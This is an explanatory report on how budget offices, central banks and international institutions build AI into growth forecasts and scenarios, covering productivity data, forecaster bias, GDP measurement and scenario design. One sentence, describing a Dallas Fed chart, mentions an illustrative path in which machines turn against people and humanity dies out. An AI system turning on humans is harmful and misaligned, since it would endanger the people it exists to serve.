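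Spending plans have increased since then. In February, large technology companies had committed about $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion in total capital spending for the year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). CBO's investment forecast may therefore be too low. But some of the extra money covers higher prices, which do not add to real GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that the boom has pushed up prices for memory chips and other inputs to data centres.

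*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS paper published in January, found that the AI investment boom was about as large relative to the economy as the US shale oil boom of the mid-2010s, and about half as large as the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Investment on that scale can clearly affect a two-year forecast. It is a much weaker guide to productivity in 2036, because companies also invest heavily in technologies that disappoint them.

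### Small productivity gains so far

National productivity data do not yet show a clear effect of AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on total US productivity growth appears small. More people and companies are using AI, but most companies use it lightly or not at all. The recent acceleration in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

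CSIS suggests that one such cause is that many companies kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and later let their workforces shrink or grow more slowly, which raised output per hour without any new technology. After 2022, growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. An industry's exposure to AI did not predict where hours growth slowed, on any of six measures, or where productivity accelerated.

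The industry productivity figures end in 2024, so they are better evidence about the start of the acceleration than about AI's effect in 2025 and 2026. But TFP growth across the whole economy has also been weak more recently, once adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. It was only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

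CSIS concludes that forecasters have started to rely on gains that may not last. It calculates that if the recent acceleration turns out to be temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. But each 0.1-point overestimate of annual productivity growth adds $300 billion, so CBO would have to overestimate growth by more than 0.7 points a year to produce an error that large. CBO's forecast includes only about 0.1 points for AI. If AI added nothing, the error would be closer to $300 billion.

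Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of Dynan's co-authors, thinks the allowance is too small. He told Columbia Gorge News that if he were writing a forecast now, he would "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence". His view is compatible with everything CSIS says about the data, because weak gains up to early 2026 could be followed by much larger ones in the 2030s, as happened with electrification after 1919.

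The usage-based estimates by Korinek and colleagues also suggest that CBO's figure is low. If AI was already adding 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to US TFP growth by mid-2026, as their inputs imply, CBO's figure of 0.1 points a year allows for little or no growth in AI's contribution as more companies adopt it, unless AI mostly replaces gains that other technologies would have produced.

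## Why baselines stay close to the past trend

In the autumn of 2025, most long-run forecasts for US growth were almost identical. For the early 2030s, CBO and Federal Reserve officials expected growth of 1.8% a year, and the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey expected 1.9%, according to a comparison in the White House's budget documents (2026). The Conference Board, a business research group, forecast 1.9% for 2025 to 2039, according to Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* (2025). These forecasts are all close to CBO's estimate of potential output growth since 2008, which is 2.0% a year.

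Forecasters who want the most accurate forecast have some good reasons to stay this close to the trend. They also have other motives, such as fear of embarrassment, that make them cautious without improving their forecasts.

### Steady growth through several technologies

US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes Jones's chart of average income per person since 1870, in which the Depression and the wartime rebound stand out but income keeps returning to the 2% trend. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet did not change that trend for long. In a 1995 paper, Jones wrote that an economist in 1929 could have made a quite accurate forecast for 1987 by extending the trend since 1880.

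Unusually fast growth also tends to fade. In 1993, William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers compared countries' growth rates from one decade to the next and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3. A country that beat the average by 2 percentage points in one decade would, on average, beat it by 0.2 to 0.6 points in the next. Forecasters who see a few strong years have good reason to project only a small part of the improvement.

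The 150-year trend of 2% annual growth in output per person supports CBO's baseline less than it seems to, because the baseline assumes slower growth. CBO expects the population to grow by about 0.3% a year, so its forecast of 1.8% growth in total output implies that output per person will grow by only 1.5%. If output per person grew by 2%, total output would grow by 2.3%. CBO is extending the slower growth of the past two decades rather than the 150-year trend.

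The 150 years also begin after the Industrial Revolution, the best-known structural break from new technology. An English forecaster in 1750 with several centuries of data would have projected almost no growth.

Growth also did not stay steady by itself. In a 2002 paper, Jones attributed most of the growth in US output per worker since 1950 to increases in education and research, neither of which can rise forever. On this account, the economy needed ever more of both to keep growing at 2%. AI might only continue that pattern, or it might break it if it can do the research itself.

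Jones thinks AI could well speed up growth, but that "weak links" will slow the acceleration, much as in Baumol's cost disease. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Moving tasks from people to machines therefore raises growth. Weak links are a good reason to expect modest gains over the next few years, but this argument becomes less convincing as machines take over more of the remaining tasks.

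### The middle of the range

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy can still publish a baseline close to the past trend, because that chance hardly changes the most likely outcome or the median.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a median forecast, as CBO does, and that without a boom, average growth over ten years follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. A 10% chance of a boom raises the median to 1.9%, whether the boom would bring growth of 5% or 30%. A 30% chance raises it to 2.2%.

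Forecasters who see only a small chance of a boom are therefore right to leave the baseline almost unchanged, but they should still account for the boom elsewhere in what they publish. CBO does publish a wide range for growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation. It sees a two-thirds chance that this growth will average 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The White House's projections imply about 5.1%. If growth is as likely to fall above CBO's range as below it, CBO gives nominal growth at least that fast about a one-in-six chance, though some of that chance comes from high inflation.

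CBO gives faster growth less attention in its budget scenarios. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion. Readers can reverse the signs to see what slightly better conditions would do, but the changes are too small to show much about the effects of a boom.

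### CBO's 1.8% and the White House's 3.0%

CBO's legal mandate can't explain why its allowance for AI is small. The Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires CBO's baseline to follow current law on taxes and spending, but it leaves productivity to CBO's judgement. CBO has already used that freedom to add 0.1 percentage points a year for AI.

The White House forecasts economic growth of 3.0% a year. In its economic report, it expects output per hour in the nonfarm business sector to grow by 2.9% a year, compared with 2.1% from 1953 to 2019. It credits deregulation, tax policy and AI, without saying how much each contributes. CBO's January 2025 projections imply productivity growth of about 1.6% a year in the early 2030s, so productivity accounts for most of the gap between the two economic growth forecasts.

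The White House could also claim to be following a trend, since total output grew by 3.0% a year from 1953 to 2019. But the population aged 16 and over grew by 1.4% a year in that period, and the White House expects only 0.5% from now on, so faster productivity growth would have to make up the difference.

Different policy assumptions explain part of the gap between the two institutions' forecasts. But both forecasts already include the 2025 tax law, and both institutions can see the same evidence about AI, so much of the remaining gap reflects judgement.

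Optimistic assumptions make a budget look much more affordable. The think-tank analysis *CBO’s Estimate of the President’s FY 2027 Budget*, from American Action Forum, puts federal debt in 2036 at 94% of GDP on the administration's assumptions and 121% on CBO's. Revenue over eleven years is $7.8 trillion lower on CBO's assumptions. American Action Forum attributes this to slower growth, but the White House's rule of thumb suggests that 1.2 points of growth are worth only about $5.2 trillion, so other differences probably contribute.

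An error in a growth forecast adds more to deficits the longer it lasts. The White House estimates that if growth is 1 percentage point below forecast in 2026 and output then catches up, deficits through 2036 rise by about $130 billion. If the lost output is never recovered, they rise by $1.3 trillion. If growth is 1 point lower every year, they rise by $4.3 trillion.

Growth above the forecast would reduce deficits by about as much, but a government can more easily cope with a windfall than a shortfall. It can spend unexpected revenue later, whereas if it overestimates growth, it may already have promised the money, as the United States did after CBO projected large surpluses in 2001. This is a good reason for Congress to budget cautiously, but not for CBO to lower its forecast, because Congress would then no longer know what CBO expects.

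The White House also compares how accurate each group's forecasts have been since 2002. Average errors are in percentage points of annual growth, and a positive average error means that forecasts were too high on average.

| Forecaster | Average error, two-year forecasts | Average size of error, two-year forecasts | Average error, six-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
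| CBO | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Blue Chip | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

(The original table labels the six-year figures as consumer price errors, apparently by mistake, since they appear under the heading for real GDP.)

Administrations have been the most optimistic. The White House attributes this optimism partly to policies that never took effect. More recently, the Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. Growth was about 2.2% in fiscal 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a White House spokesperson had said the president's policies would "prove the forecasters wrong", and one year is too short to settle that.

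The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a 2011 study of official forecasts in 33 countries, Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel found that the forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially those looking three years ahead. Chile avoided the problem by having independent panels of experts estimate trend growth and the long-run copper price.

Independence therefore seems to make forecasts more cautious mainly by removing the pressure to be optimistic. CBO's forecasts have still been too high on average, and CBO (2017) reported that it tended to overestimate economic trends over the longer term. Based on its record since 2002, CBO has no reason to raise all its forecasts. But that record excludes the late 1990s, when CBO's forecasts were much too low, so it isn't evidence of how well CBO would handle another boom.

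Independence can also push forecasters to stay close to the past trend. CBO works for both parties, and a large allowance for AI would help whichever party wanted to cut taxes or spend more. Staff can defend a 25-year average more easily than a judgement about a new technology. This may help explain why CBO adds only 0.1 points for AI, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is the right number.

### Slow revisions and the pull of the consensus

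In 1987, the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for whether forecasters revise their forecasts too slowly. If a forecast already reflects all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the next revision. Nordhaus found that each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before. He suggested, as one possible explanation, that forecasters smooth their revisions because customers might take a jumpy forecast as a sign of inconsistency.

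Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko measured the delay in 2015 by comparing forecast errors with the latest revision to the average forecast:

actual outcome − forecast = β × latest revision

If forecasters fully adjust to news, β is zero. For US inflation forecasts, the estimated β was about 1.2. When forecasters raised their average inflation forecast by 0.5 points, inflation typically turned out 0.6 points above the new forecast, so they had raised it by less than half of what was needed.

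But Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer found in 2020 that individual forecasters overreact to news more often than they underreact. The average forecast can still move slowly if forecasters notice different pieces of news at different times. Their finding weakens the idea that private forecasters hold back out of embarrassment.

The idea may fit official institutions better, because their reversals are public. Even so, slow revision of a productivity trend is partly justified, since a real change can take a decade to confirm. A long run of errors in the same direction, like the OBR's before it cut its forecast in 2025, is a sign that revision is too slow.

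Forecasters may also copy each other. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in a 1990 model that managers who care about their reputations may ignore their own information and follow the crowd, because people blame them less for a mistake that everyone made. The evidence on economic forecasters is mixed. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in 1999 that Blue Chip forecasters at firms with the most to gain from publicity made more unusual predictions. Owen Lamont found that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established, perhaps because younger forecasters stay close to it to protect their careers.

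Staying near the consensus can also be good forecasting, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. How much it helps depends on how similar the mistakes are. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

error variance of the average / error variance of one forecast = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Averaging 40 forecasts removes 97.5% of the error variance if the forecasters' errors are unrelated, but only about 20% if the correlation between them is 0.8. Forecasters who all extend the same productivity data will tend to miss the same break, even if none of them copies another. Their agreement on 1.8% or 1.9% is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among forecasters with unrelated errors.

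The consensus can also change. CRFB's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget* lists the Fed's long-run growth estimate as 2.0%, up from 1.8% in December 2025.

### Models that return to a fixed growth rate

CBO projects potential output with what CBO (2025) calls a "Solow-type growth model", after the economist Robert Solow. In the simplest version, long-run growth depends on just two numbers:

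growth of output per worker = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

With a capital share of one third, TFP growth of 1.1% a year raises output per worker by about 1.65% a year in the long run, and TFP growth of 2.1% raises it by 3.15%. As with FRB/US, the model will show a break only if staff put one in.

Central banks' DSGE models are harder to change. Economists solve them by removing the long-run trend and then working out how the economy behaves close to it. A permanently faster growth rate would require a new trend and a new solution.

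Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that steady growth with stable income shares generally requires technology to act as if it increased the number of workers. A machine that replaces workers altogether may not fit that description, so a modeller who wants steady growth has to leave out some of the ways AI might matter most.

Economists chose these assumptions partly because growth and labour's share of income had been fairly steady for a long time, so the models add no evidence beyond the historical record. If a modeller fixes the growth rate at 1.8%, the forecast's return to 1.8% reflects only that assumption.

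### AI in the GDP statistics

Some critics think that forecasters rely too heavily on GDP figures that leave out most of what AI does. GDP counts final purchases, including a company's spending on a data centre (investment) and a family's spending on a chatbot (consumption). But if a law firm pays for the same chatbot, the payment is a business cost, and total GDP rises only if the firm produces more. A free chatbot has no price, so a measure based on revenue misses it.

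Even investment in AI is hard to isolate. The White House reports that investment in data-centre buildings grew by 20.1% in 2025 but was only 0.13% of GDP and added about 0.03 percentage points to growth. These figures exclude the computers inside, which official statistics don't separate from computers bought for other purposes. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but much of that has little to do with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also counts the services that technology companies sell and gets a larger contribution to growth, though it probably overstates AI's share for the same reason.

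*Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), treats AI as if it were a separate island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. It counts training new models as investment. On this basis, US "AI GDP" rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, about 0.8% of the US economy that year.

They then adjust for quality. The price of a given level of AI performance, per unit of text, has been falling by about 97% a year. Models also give longer answers now, which brings the fall to about 94%, so the same money buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. After this adjustment and a similar one for training, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025. Official statisticians rarely record price declines of even 20 to 30% a year.

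Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry using conventional data for ten-year revenue projections will greatly underestimate the chance that AI erodes taxes on wages. Even without the quality adjustment, AI GDP has been growing by about 145% a year. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a quarter of the White House's GDP projection for that year. Growth that fast can't last long, but a forecaster who extends total output from its past average implicitly assumes it will stop while AI is still a small part of the economy.

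The measurement problem is a weaker criticism of today's baselines. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that it currently makes much difference to total GDP. They calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the quality improvement had passed into final output, but they present these figures as upper bounds. They measure quality with benchmark tests, and a model that scores much better may be only slightly more useful to a company. Computer chips also improved enormously for decades without making GDP growth explosive. Tax revenue depends on incomes in dollars, so unmeasured improvements in chatbots have little effect on a budget forecast.

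Their stronger argument is about what could happen if AI can replace workers. Better chips still needed people to use them, which limited how much they could raise output. Businesses would compare the price of AI that can replace workers with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. Its price might then stop falling so fast, and growth that the statistics had mostly missed could appear in GDP quite suddenly. Even a budget office that forecast GDP correctly could get tax revenue wrong if income moved from wages to profits and the government taxed profits less.

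These arguments justify tracking AI separately and taking seriously the possibility of a large change in the tax base. But forecasters can't yet use them to work out how much to add to the baseline, because nobody knows how much final output each unit of AI production will create.

### New eras that failed to arrive

The usual reply to such critics is that people have announced new economic eras before. In 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that automated machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with hardly any workers. The next year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Instead, productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Forecasters who raised their estimates in 2000 were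 similarly disappointed a few years later.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, but Simon was wrong mainly because the machines he expected didn't exist. AI can now do much of the intellectual work he had in mind, so his failed prediction is weak evidence about what happens once such machines are available.

The slow spread of earlier technologies is more relevant, because even the ones that worked spread slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. This is probably the best reason to keep the baseline close to trend for the next two or three years. It is a weaker reason for 2036, and weaker still for CBO's debt projections, which run to 2056. Companies will have had thirty years to adopt AI by then, yet CBO still projects TFP growth no faster than in the past two decades.

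## Building scenarios beside the baseline

An institution can keep its baseline close to the past trend and still plan for a larger change by publishing scenarios. Its forecasters can build a scenario without expecting it to happen.

### How forecasters build a scenario

Suppose a budget office wants to know what rapid adoption of AI would do to the economy by 2036. The work has five steps.

1. Choose the drivers that are both uncertain and important, such as how fast AI improves, how quickly companies adopt it, and whether it mostly helps workers or replaces them. Two possible values for each already give eight combinations, so the office keeps the three or four that matter most for the budget.
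2. Set consistent paths for everything that depends on these drivers. Rapid adoption requires more data centres, imported chips and electricity, so the office can't combine it with the baseline's forecast for investment.
3. Run the paths through a model to estimate growth, interest rates, wages and tax revenue.
4. Check the side effects on prices, jobs and finance, especially those the model handles poorly. If output grows but unemployment doubles, many households may be unable to repay their loans.
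5. Publish the data that would show which path the economy is following.

### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

Before 2024, the Bank of England regularly published a scenario with constant interest rates, but only occasionally used scenarios to explore other risks. In July 2023, with British inflation still far above target, the Bank announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024) found in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks' forecasts had deteriorated by a similar amount.

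He was more critical of how the staff produced the forecasts. Some of the software was out of date, and the main model, a DSGE model called COMPASS, had serious shortcomings that staff had patched over the years. The result was so unwieldy that it limited their ability to build scenarios.

The staff also tended to make small changes to the previous forecast. Bernanke warned that this "incrementalism", combined with ad hoc judgements, can hide changes in the structure of the economy. Britain's budget forecasters had a similar problem when they kept their productivity assumption almost unchanged for eight years. Bernanke recommended that staff highlight large errors that surprises in oil prices or interest rates can't explain, and meet policymakers regularly to discuss whether the economy has changed.

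He recommended four uses for scenarios. Policymakers can compare the effects of different interest-rate paths, or estimate how much damage a risk such as an oil shock would do. They can examine what their chosen policy would lead to if they are wrong about how the economy works. They can also rerun an old forecast with the oil prices and interest rates that actually occurred, to see how much of the error came from the model or their own judgement.

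Testing a policy against a mistaken view of the economy is the most useful of these for a possible break in productivity. Orphanides built a scenario of this kind when he calculated how much inflation an exaggerated output gap could cause. The Fed could have done a similar calculation in 1970, without knowing that productivity growth was slowing, by working out what would happen if its estimate of potential output was too high.

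Bernanke also wanted the Bank to publish some of its scenarios and put less emphasis on the central forecast, which assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even when policymakers disagree with that path. He recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of outcomes as shaded bands around the forecast, because he thought they had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention.

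The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Ben Bernanke's recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios beside its baseline, one in which uncertainty made households and companies spend less and one in which inflation lasted longer.

In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the asset manager T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise UK risk premia, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. This concern is valid if investors can't tell which path policymakers believe in. But publishing a single path that policymakers don't believe in can also mislead investors.

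Coroneo (2026) later found in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years. This suggests that the central forecast was still useful. The case for scenarios therefore rests mainly on helping policymakers prepare for several outcomes, since even a more accurate central forecast would describe only one.

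### The IMF's reference forecast

In April 2026, the IMF published a reference forecast instead of a baseline because war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, making it difficult to support a consistent set of assumptions in real time. It also published two scenarios for a longer war. The table compares all three, from the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), with its October forecast.

| Forecast or scenario | Average oil price in 2026 | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 |
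|---|---|---|---|
| April reference forecast | $82 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| April adverse scenario | About $100 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| April severe scenario | About $110 | About 2.0% | 2.2% |
| October forecast | $96 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

For the April figures, the IMF's country desks built the reference forecast, while staff used a global model for the two scenarios and measured their effects against the January forecast of 3.3% growth in 2026. The adverse scenario therefore puts growth 0.8 points below the January forecast but only 0.6 points below the reference forecast.

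By October, the oil price was close to its level in the adverse scenario, but the growth forecast still matched the reference forecast. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the resilience of growth largely to AI investment. Oil producers and buyers also adapted. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF estimated that closing the strait would by itself have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026. The loss fell to about 0.3 points because producers rerouted oil from the Gulf and pumped more elsewhere, and buyers drew on stocks.

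The adverse scenario was a useful warning, but it shows how a forecaster can get the main driver roughly right and still be wrong about growth. It also assumed tighter financial conditions and higher inflation expectations, and it left out an AI boom stronger than the one in the forecast.

The IMF had also published a reference forecast a year earlier, after the United States announced large tariffs in April 2025. In that forecast, the world economy grew by 2.8% in 2025, but by April 2026 the IMF estimated that growth had been 3.4%. IMF staff then used their model to explain the difference, an example of Bernanke's fourth use of scenarios. They attributed about a quarter of it to tariffs doing less harm than expected, and the rest to factors including easier financial conditions, government spending and AI investment.

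In both years, AI investment helped offset a shock unrelated to AI. Forecasters building scenarios about war or trade would therefore benefit from running each one with both a strong and a weak AI boom.

### Three sizes of productivity boom

The World Bank's June 2026 exercise is simple enough to reproduce by hand. In its baseline, world TFP grows 0.8% a year in both the 2020s and the 2030s. Three scenarios raise annual TFP growth over 2026–2039. The first adds 0.6 percentage points, the midpoint of published estimates of AI's effect. The second adds 1 point, in line with more optimistic estimates. The third, which the World Bank calls transformative, raises TFP growth to about 2.7% a year, the fastest ten-year rate in its historical data for individual economies.

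The World Bank uses a standard production function and passes each increase in TFP growth straight into potential output:

potential growth in the scenario = baseline potential growth + (TFP growth in the scenario − 0.8)

It expects potential growth of about 2.2% a year in the 2020s. If the baseline stays at that rate through the 2030s, the scenarios give roughly these results.

| Case | TFP growth (% a year) | Potential growth (% a year) | Potential output in 2039 compared with baseline |
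|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 2.2 | – |
| Midpoint of estimates | 1.4 | 2.8 | 9% higher |
| Optimistic | 1.8 | 3.2 | 15% higher |
| Transformative | 2.7 | 4.1 | 29% higher |

World potential growth was 3.6% a year in the 2000s and 2.8% in the 2010s. A typical estimate of AI's effect would therefore return growth to its 2010s pace, and even the optimistic case would leave it below the 2000s rate. Only the transformative case would exceed that rate, making the 2030s the strongest period of world growth since the 1970s.

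The World Bank left out several things that could change these results, including any extra investment. If companies respond to higher productivity by adding capital, as they do in the growth model CBO uses, each extra percentage point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.5 points to output growth. The transformative case would then reach about 5% instead of 4.1%.

Other simplifications make the gains too large. The extra productivity starts at full strength in 2026, although new technologies usually spread slowly at first. Poor countries also gain as much as rich ones, despite having fewer data centres and less reliable internet access. The World Bank therefore describes its scenarios as "upper-bound exercises".

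The World Bank's transformative case puts an upper bound on how widely the gains could spread, but not on how large they could be. The Bank took the growth rate from the past, so the case can't include anything that no economy has experienced. It would be remarkable for the whole world to match the best decade of a single economy. Even so, world output growing at 4.1% a year would take about 17 years to double, which is far from explosive growth.

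Oxford Economics' cases are smaller. Santaniello and Moroz (2026), in *Modelling AI’s macroeconomic impact*, explain that the firm added three adjustable assumptions, or "levers", to its existing global model. These are the share of tasks that generative AI could perform or support, the share of those tasks for which companies use it, and how far it replaces workers. The model then calculates the effects on output, prices, wages, trade and financial markets.

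In the firm's baseline, generative AI makes the US economy about 3.5% more productive over ten years and 4.5% more productive in the long run. The ten-year figure equals the top of the range that the firm and Cognizant published in January 2024. Baseline world growth averages 2.4% a year in the 2030s. In the "Breakthrough" scenario, companies adopt AI faster and world growth averages close to 3%. In "Disappointment", adoption is slower, productivity gains are smaller, and growth is about 2.2%.

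After ten years, world output would be about 6% above the baseline in Breakthrough and 2% below it in Disappointment. The 6% is more than the long-run gain that Oxford Economics expects for the United States in its baseline. Earlier adoption alone could hardly produce that much, so Breakthrough probably also includes larger productivity gains, more investment or both. Growth still returns towards its baseline rate once most companies have adopted AI, so Breakthrough has a large effect on the level of output but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

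The IMF cites a similar range, in which faster gains from AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term. Apart from the World Bank's transformative case, these optimistic scenarios all assume that AI adds at most about 1 point a year to growth.

### Jobs, prices and finance

Two scenarios with similar growth can describe very different economies. In Oxford Economics' "Disruption" scenario, productivity rises about as much as in Breakthrough, but displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. They spend less, which cancels out part of the gain, and world growth averages 2.8% a year in the 2030s instead of nearly 3%.

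Growth figures would be almost useless for telling these two scenarios apart. If world growth varied randomly by about 1 point from year to year, a forecaster who started out undecided would typically need more than a century of data to become 90% confident that the trend was 3% and not 2.8%. Data on unemployment and pay should distinguish the scenarios much sooner. A finance ministry would also care more about the differences in unemployment and pay than about 0.2 points of growth, because job losses reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits.

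The IMF's April 2026 report has a scenario in which companies stop expecting large productivity gains from AI. US investment falls 3% below the reference forecast in 2026, and US share prices drop by 20%, about half as much as after the dot-com bubble. Borrowing becomes more expensive, and investors become less willing to hold US assets.

These changes leave world output 1.2% lower in 2026 and US output 1.5% lower. The fall in AI investment accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3 points of the world total, so a forecaster who modelled only that fall would miss about three quarters of the lost output. Lower share prices and tighter credit account for 0.6 to 0.7 points, and higher long-term interest rates for about 0.3.

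The IMF also modelled an AI surge, in which US business investment rises to 5% above the reference forecast by 2030. US output is only 0.5% higher in 2027, partly because American companies import so much of their AI equipment. Inflation rises by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so the Fed raises interest rates by less than a quarter of a percentage point. World output rises by 0.3%, with emerging Asian economies gaining from the extra orders.

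But the IMF published the surge as one part of a larger scenario that also includes Chinese export subsidies, weak European productivity and new tariffs between China, the euro area and the United States. Together, these leave world output roughly unchanged, so the total doesn't show the gain from AI. The combination may be plausible, but readers interested in AI have to use the IMF's charts to separate its effect from the others.

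### Scenarios with human-level AI

None of these exercises includes AI that can do most people's jobs. IMF staff tried to consider that possibility at a December 2025 workshop organised with the University of Virginia. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups. Each group discussed what one scenario would mean for particular topics, such as jobs, trade or financial stability. The groups first assumed that governments would not change their policies, then discussed how governments might respond.

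In both workshop scenarios, AI matches human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s it is technically able to do most mental and physical work. The organisers took these dates from the heads of leading AI companies and noted that they were much earlier than typical economic forecasts imply. The two scenarios differ in how quickly societies adopt the technology.

In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow the adoption of AI. Investors lose confidence in 2027, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. In "runaway diffusion", companies adopt AI with few restrictions, robots build more robots, and employers in many parts of the economy treat human workers as optional.

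Choosing adoption as the main driver was sensible, given how long factories took to use electricity well. Because both scenarios assume rapid technical progress, forecasters can't use better benchmark scores to tell them apart. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend tracking how much companies invest in AI, what it costs, how widely and intensively they use it, and which occupations it affects. They don't give thresholds, so forecasters would still have to decide how much adoption justifies switching from one scenario to the other.

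The participants identified problems that the smaller scenarios mostly leave out, though they did not estimate growth rates. Prices could rise or fall under rapid adoption, since automation increases supply while job losses reduce what households can spend. Workers who lose their jobs might default on loans and cause losses at banks. Tax revenue would fall with wages while governments needed to spend more on support. If most production no longer needed people, unemployment would be a poor indicator of whether the economy was running below capacity.

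The name "baseline diffusion" can also cause confusion. The scenario is the slower of the workshop's two, but its assumptions about AI are far more radical than those in the IMF's published forecasts. The April 2026 reference forecast included no direct effect of AI on productivity.

A June 2025 Dallas Fed article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr charts US output per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. In one, AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which leaves output per person about 3% above the old trend. The two extreme paths both involve a "singularity", in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Output rises almost without limit in one, and falls to zero in the other because the machines turn against people and humanity dies out.

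Wynne and Derr saw little evidence at the time for giving much weight to either extreme. The chart still shows how little of the possible range most economic scenarios cover. But the extreme lines are only illustrations and don't come from a model, so a treasury can't use them to estimate tax revenue or a central bank to set interest rates.

| Exercise | Economy and period | Most favourable AI case | Least favourable AI case |
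|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | World, to 2039 | Potential growth of about 4.1% a year | Baseline, about 2.2% a year |
| Oxford Economics | World, 2030s | Growth near 3% a year | Growth of about 2.2% a year |
| IMF, April 2026 | World, 2026–27 | Output about 0.3% higher | Output 1.2% lower in 2026 |
| IMF workshop | World, five years | Fast growth with heavy job losses, no estimate | Slower and uneven gains, no estimate |
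| Dallas Fed | United States, to 2050 | Almost unlimited output | Human extinction |

The exercises with usable numbers assume moderate changes, while those with human-level AI have no estimates that a policymaker could put into a budget.

### Probabilities, spacing and the wrong model

The institutions also don't give the probabilities of their AI scenarios. A 1.2% loss of world output calls for different preparations if its probability is 20% than if it is 2%. The IMF did publish probabilities for its overall forecast, putting the chance of a US recession in 2026 at about 35% and the chance of world growth below 2% at 25%.

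IMF staff calculated those probabilities by feeding shocks from past years into a model, giving extra weight to bad years and to the oil crises of the 1970s. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk of another oil shock, but it can't produce the probability of an AI boom without historical precedent. The staff would have to judge that probability separately.

When scenarios are published without probabilities, readers tend to infer them from how the scenarios are arranged. The IMF's April set has one scenario in which world output barely changes, one in which it falls by 1.2% and one in which reforms raise it by 1.2%. The IMF describes the risks as "firmly on the downside", but readers could easily conclude from this arrangement that they are balanced. Evenly spaced scenarios are a particular problem for AI, because growth could exceed the baseline by much more than it could fall short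 if AI merely disappoints. Oxford Economics' cases reflect this asymmetry better, at 0.6 points above the baseline and 0.2 below. The World Bank's cases all lie above the baseline, so they don't show what would happen if heavy investment in AI failed to pay off.

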